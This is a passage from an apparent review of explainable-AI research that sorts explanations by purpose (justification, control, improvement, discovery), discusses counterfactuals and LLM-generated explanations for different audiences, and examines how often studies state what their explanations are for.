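In a short workshop paper, *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025) argue that people with different objectives need different counterfactuals. Someone who wants a better decision needs changes that are realistic and within their power. A developer looking for bias also needs realistic cases, but these should include changes that nobody could make on request.

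One counterfactual might show that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with $10,000 more income. Another might show that $1,000 more would have been enough if the applicant were a different gender. The second is useless as advice, but it could reveal that the model discriminates. A security engineer needs even fewer restrictions on which counterfactuals to consider, because an attacker might leave a field blank or enter an impossible age.

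The developer and the security engineer are both looking for flaws, so Adadi and Berrada's list would put them together under control. Knowing that an explanation is for control is therefore not enough to choose a counterfactual. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues did not run an experiment, so they are arguing about what people should need. They also don't discuss discovery, where an economist studying default, for example, would probably need realistic cases but not changeable features, since age might be related to default even though nobody can change their age.

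Discovery is broad too, because it covers both students and researchers. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, argue that the two have different needs. Students need correct explanations because they may be unable to spot a false claim. Kunz and Kuhlmann think researchers can usually judge a new idea for themselves, and even an explanation of a wrong answer might lead them to a useful connection. This may be too optimistic, because experts can also find false ideas convincing, as surgeons did with their theory of breast cancer.

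An explanation can teach someone without describing how the model works. In one of Kunz and Kuhlmann's examples, the answer to 12 ÷ 4 comes with a story about sharing twelve slices of pizza among four people. The story could help a child learn division, but it wouldn't show a developer how a model had calculated the answer.

### Do the purposes overlap too much?

A single explanation can serve several purposes at once. Suppose Merlin highlights a white eyebrow as the reason for identifying a marsh wren. The user can check the photograph for the eyebrow, look for it on the next wren, and tell the developers if the app has mistaken a leaf for an eyebrow. People can also pursue purposes in sequence. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) report in *EUCA*, their earlier account of the interviews, that people wanted to check whether they could trust the AI before they used it to improve their knowledge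 or health.

The best reason to distinguish purposes is that each one determines which result counts as success, even when the same person has several aims. With a bird identification app, for example, researchers can separately count how many wrong identifications users reject, how many birds users later identify without the app, and how many mistakes the app makes after retraining. An explanation might improve one of these results and not the others.

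A related objection is that the list mixes the aims of users with those of developers. Improving a model is usually a developer's aim, while justification may be for a bank defending a decision or an applicant challenging it. Mueller and colleagues suspected that users often want to understand how a system will behave in future but receive a justification of what it is doing now.

Sorting explanations by job title would not solve this problem, because people in any role may want to check a model for bias or improve it. Suresh and colleagues, whom Liao and colleagues cite, make this point and therefore describe what people know separately from what they want to achieve. Describing people's knowledge is a sensible addition to the four purposes. A doctor and a programmer might both want to find a model's errors, but the doctor may recognise an implausible diagnosis while the programmer notices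 a fault in the data.

A deeper objection comes from Miller's review, which holds that the primary function of explanation is to facilitate learning. If so, discovery would underlie justification, control and improvement rather than being a separate purpose. A loan officer who catches an error has learned something about the model, and so has a developer who fixes it.

The objection is correct that control and improvement usually involve learning, but what people learn in those cases is a means to an end and often concerns only the model. When the purpose is discovery, the knowledge itself is the goal, and a scientist or student usually wants it to be true of the world as well. Miller himself accepts that explanations can have other goals.

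Experiments also show that an explanation can serve another purpose without teaching people much. In Gajos and Mamykina's food study, recommendations with explanations improved people's choices without measurably teaching them more than simple feedback did. In Eiband and colleagues' small study, people trusted a diet app after reading placebic (uninformative) explanations. Researchers who tested only learning would miss the benefit in the food study and the danger in the diet app.

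Naming one of the four purposes does not always settle what to measure. An explanation that justifies a decision, for example, can aim to help people accept the decision, judge it soundly or challenge it successfully. Researchers also need to say who should benefit and what that person should be able to do better.

### How often do researchers state a purpose?

Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the goals of users, systems and explanations were still poorly specified. They recommended stating an explanation's goal, even when it has only one, so that researchers can test the explanation in the right setting.

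*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that most of the studies it covered did not explicitly state what their explanations were for. In papers on techniques and tools, the reviewers looked for sentences that implied a purpose. They found a single purpose in 124 papers (65%) and none in 21 (11%). Not all of these papers were user studies, so the figures don't show how often experimenters state a purpose.

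Transparency was the most common purpose in the review, and in some of the papers the researchers also expected it to increase trust indirectly. Researchers can therefore name a purpose without making clear whether an explanation succeeds when users understand the system or when they trust it.
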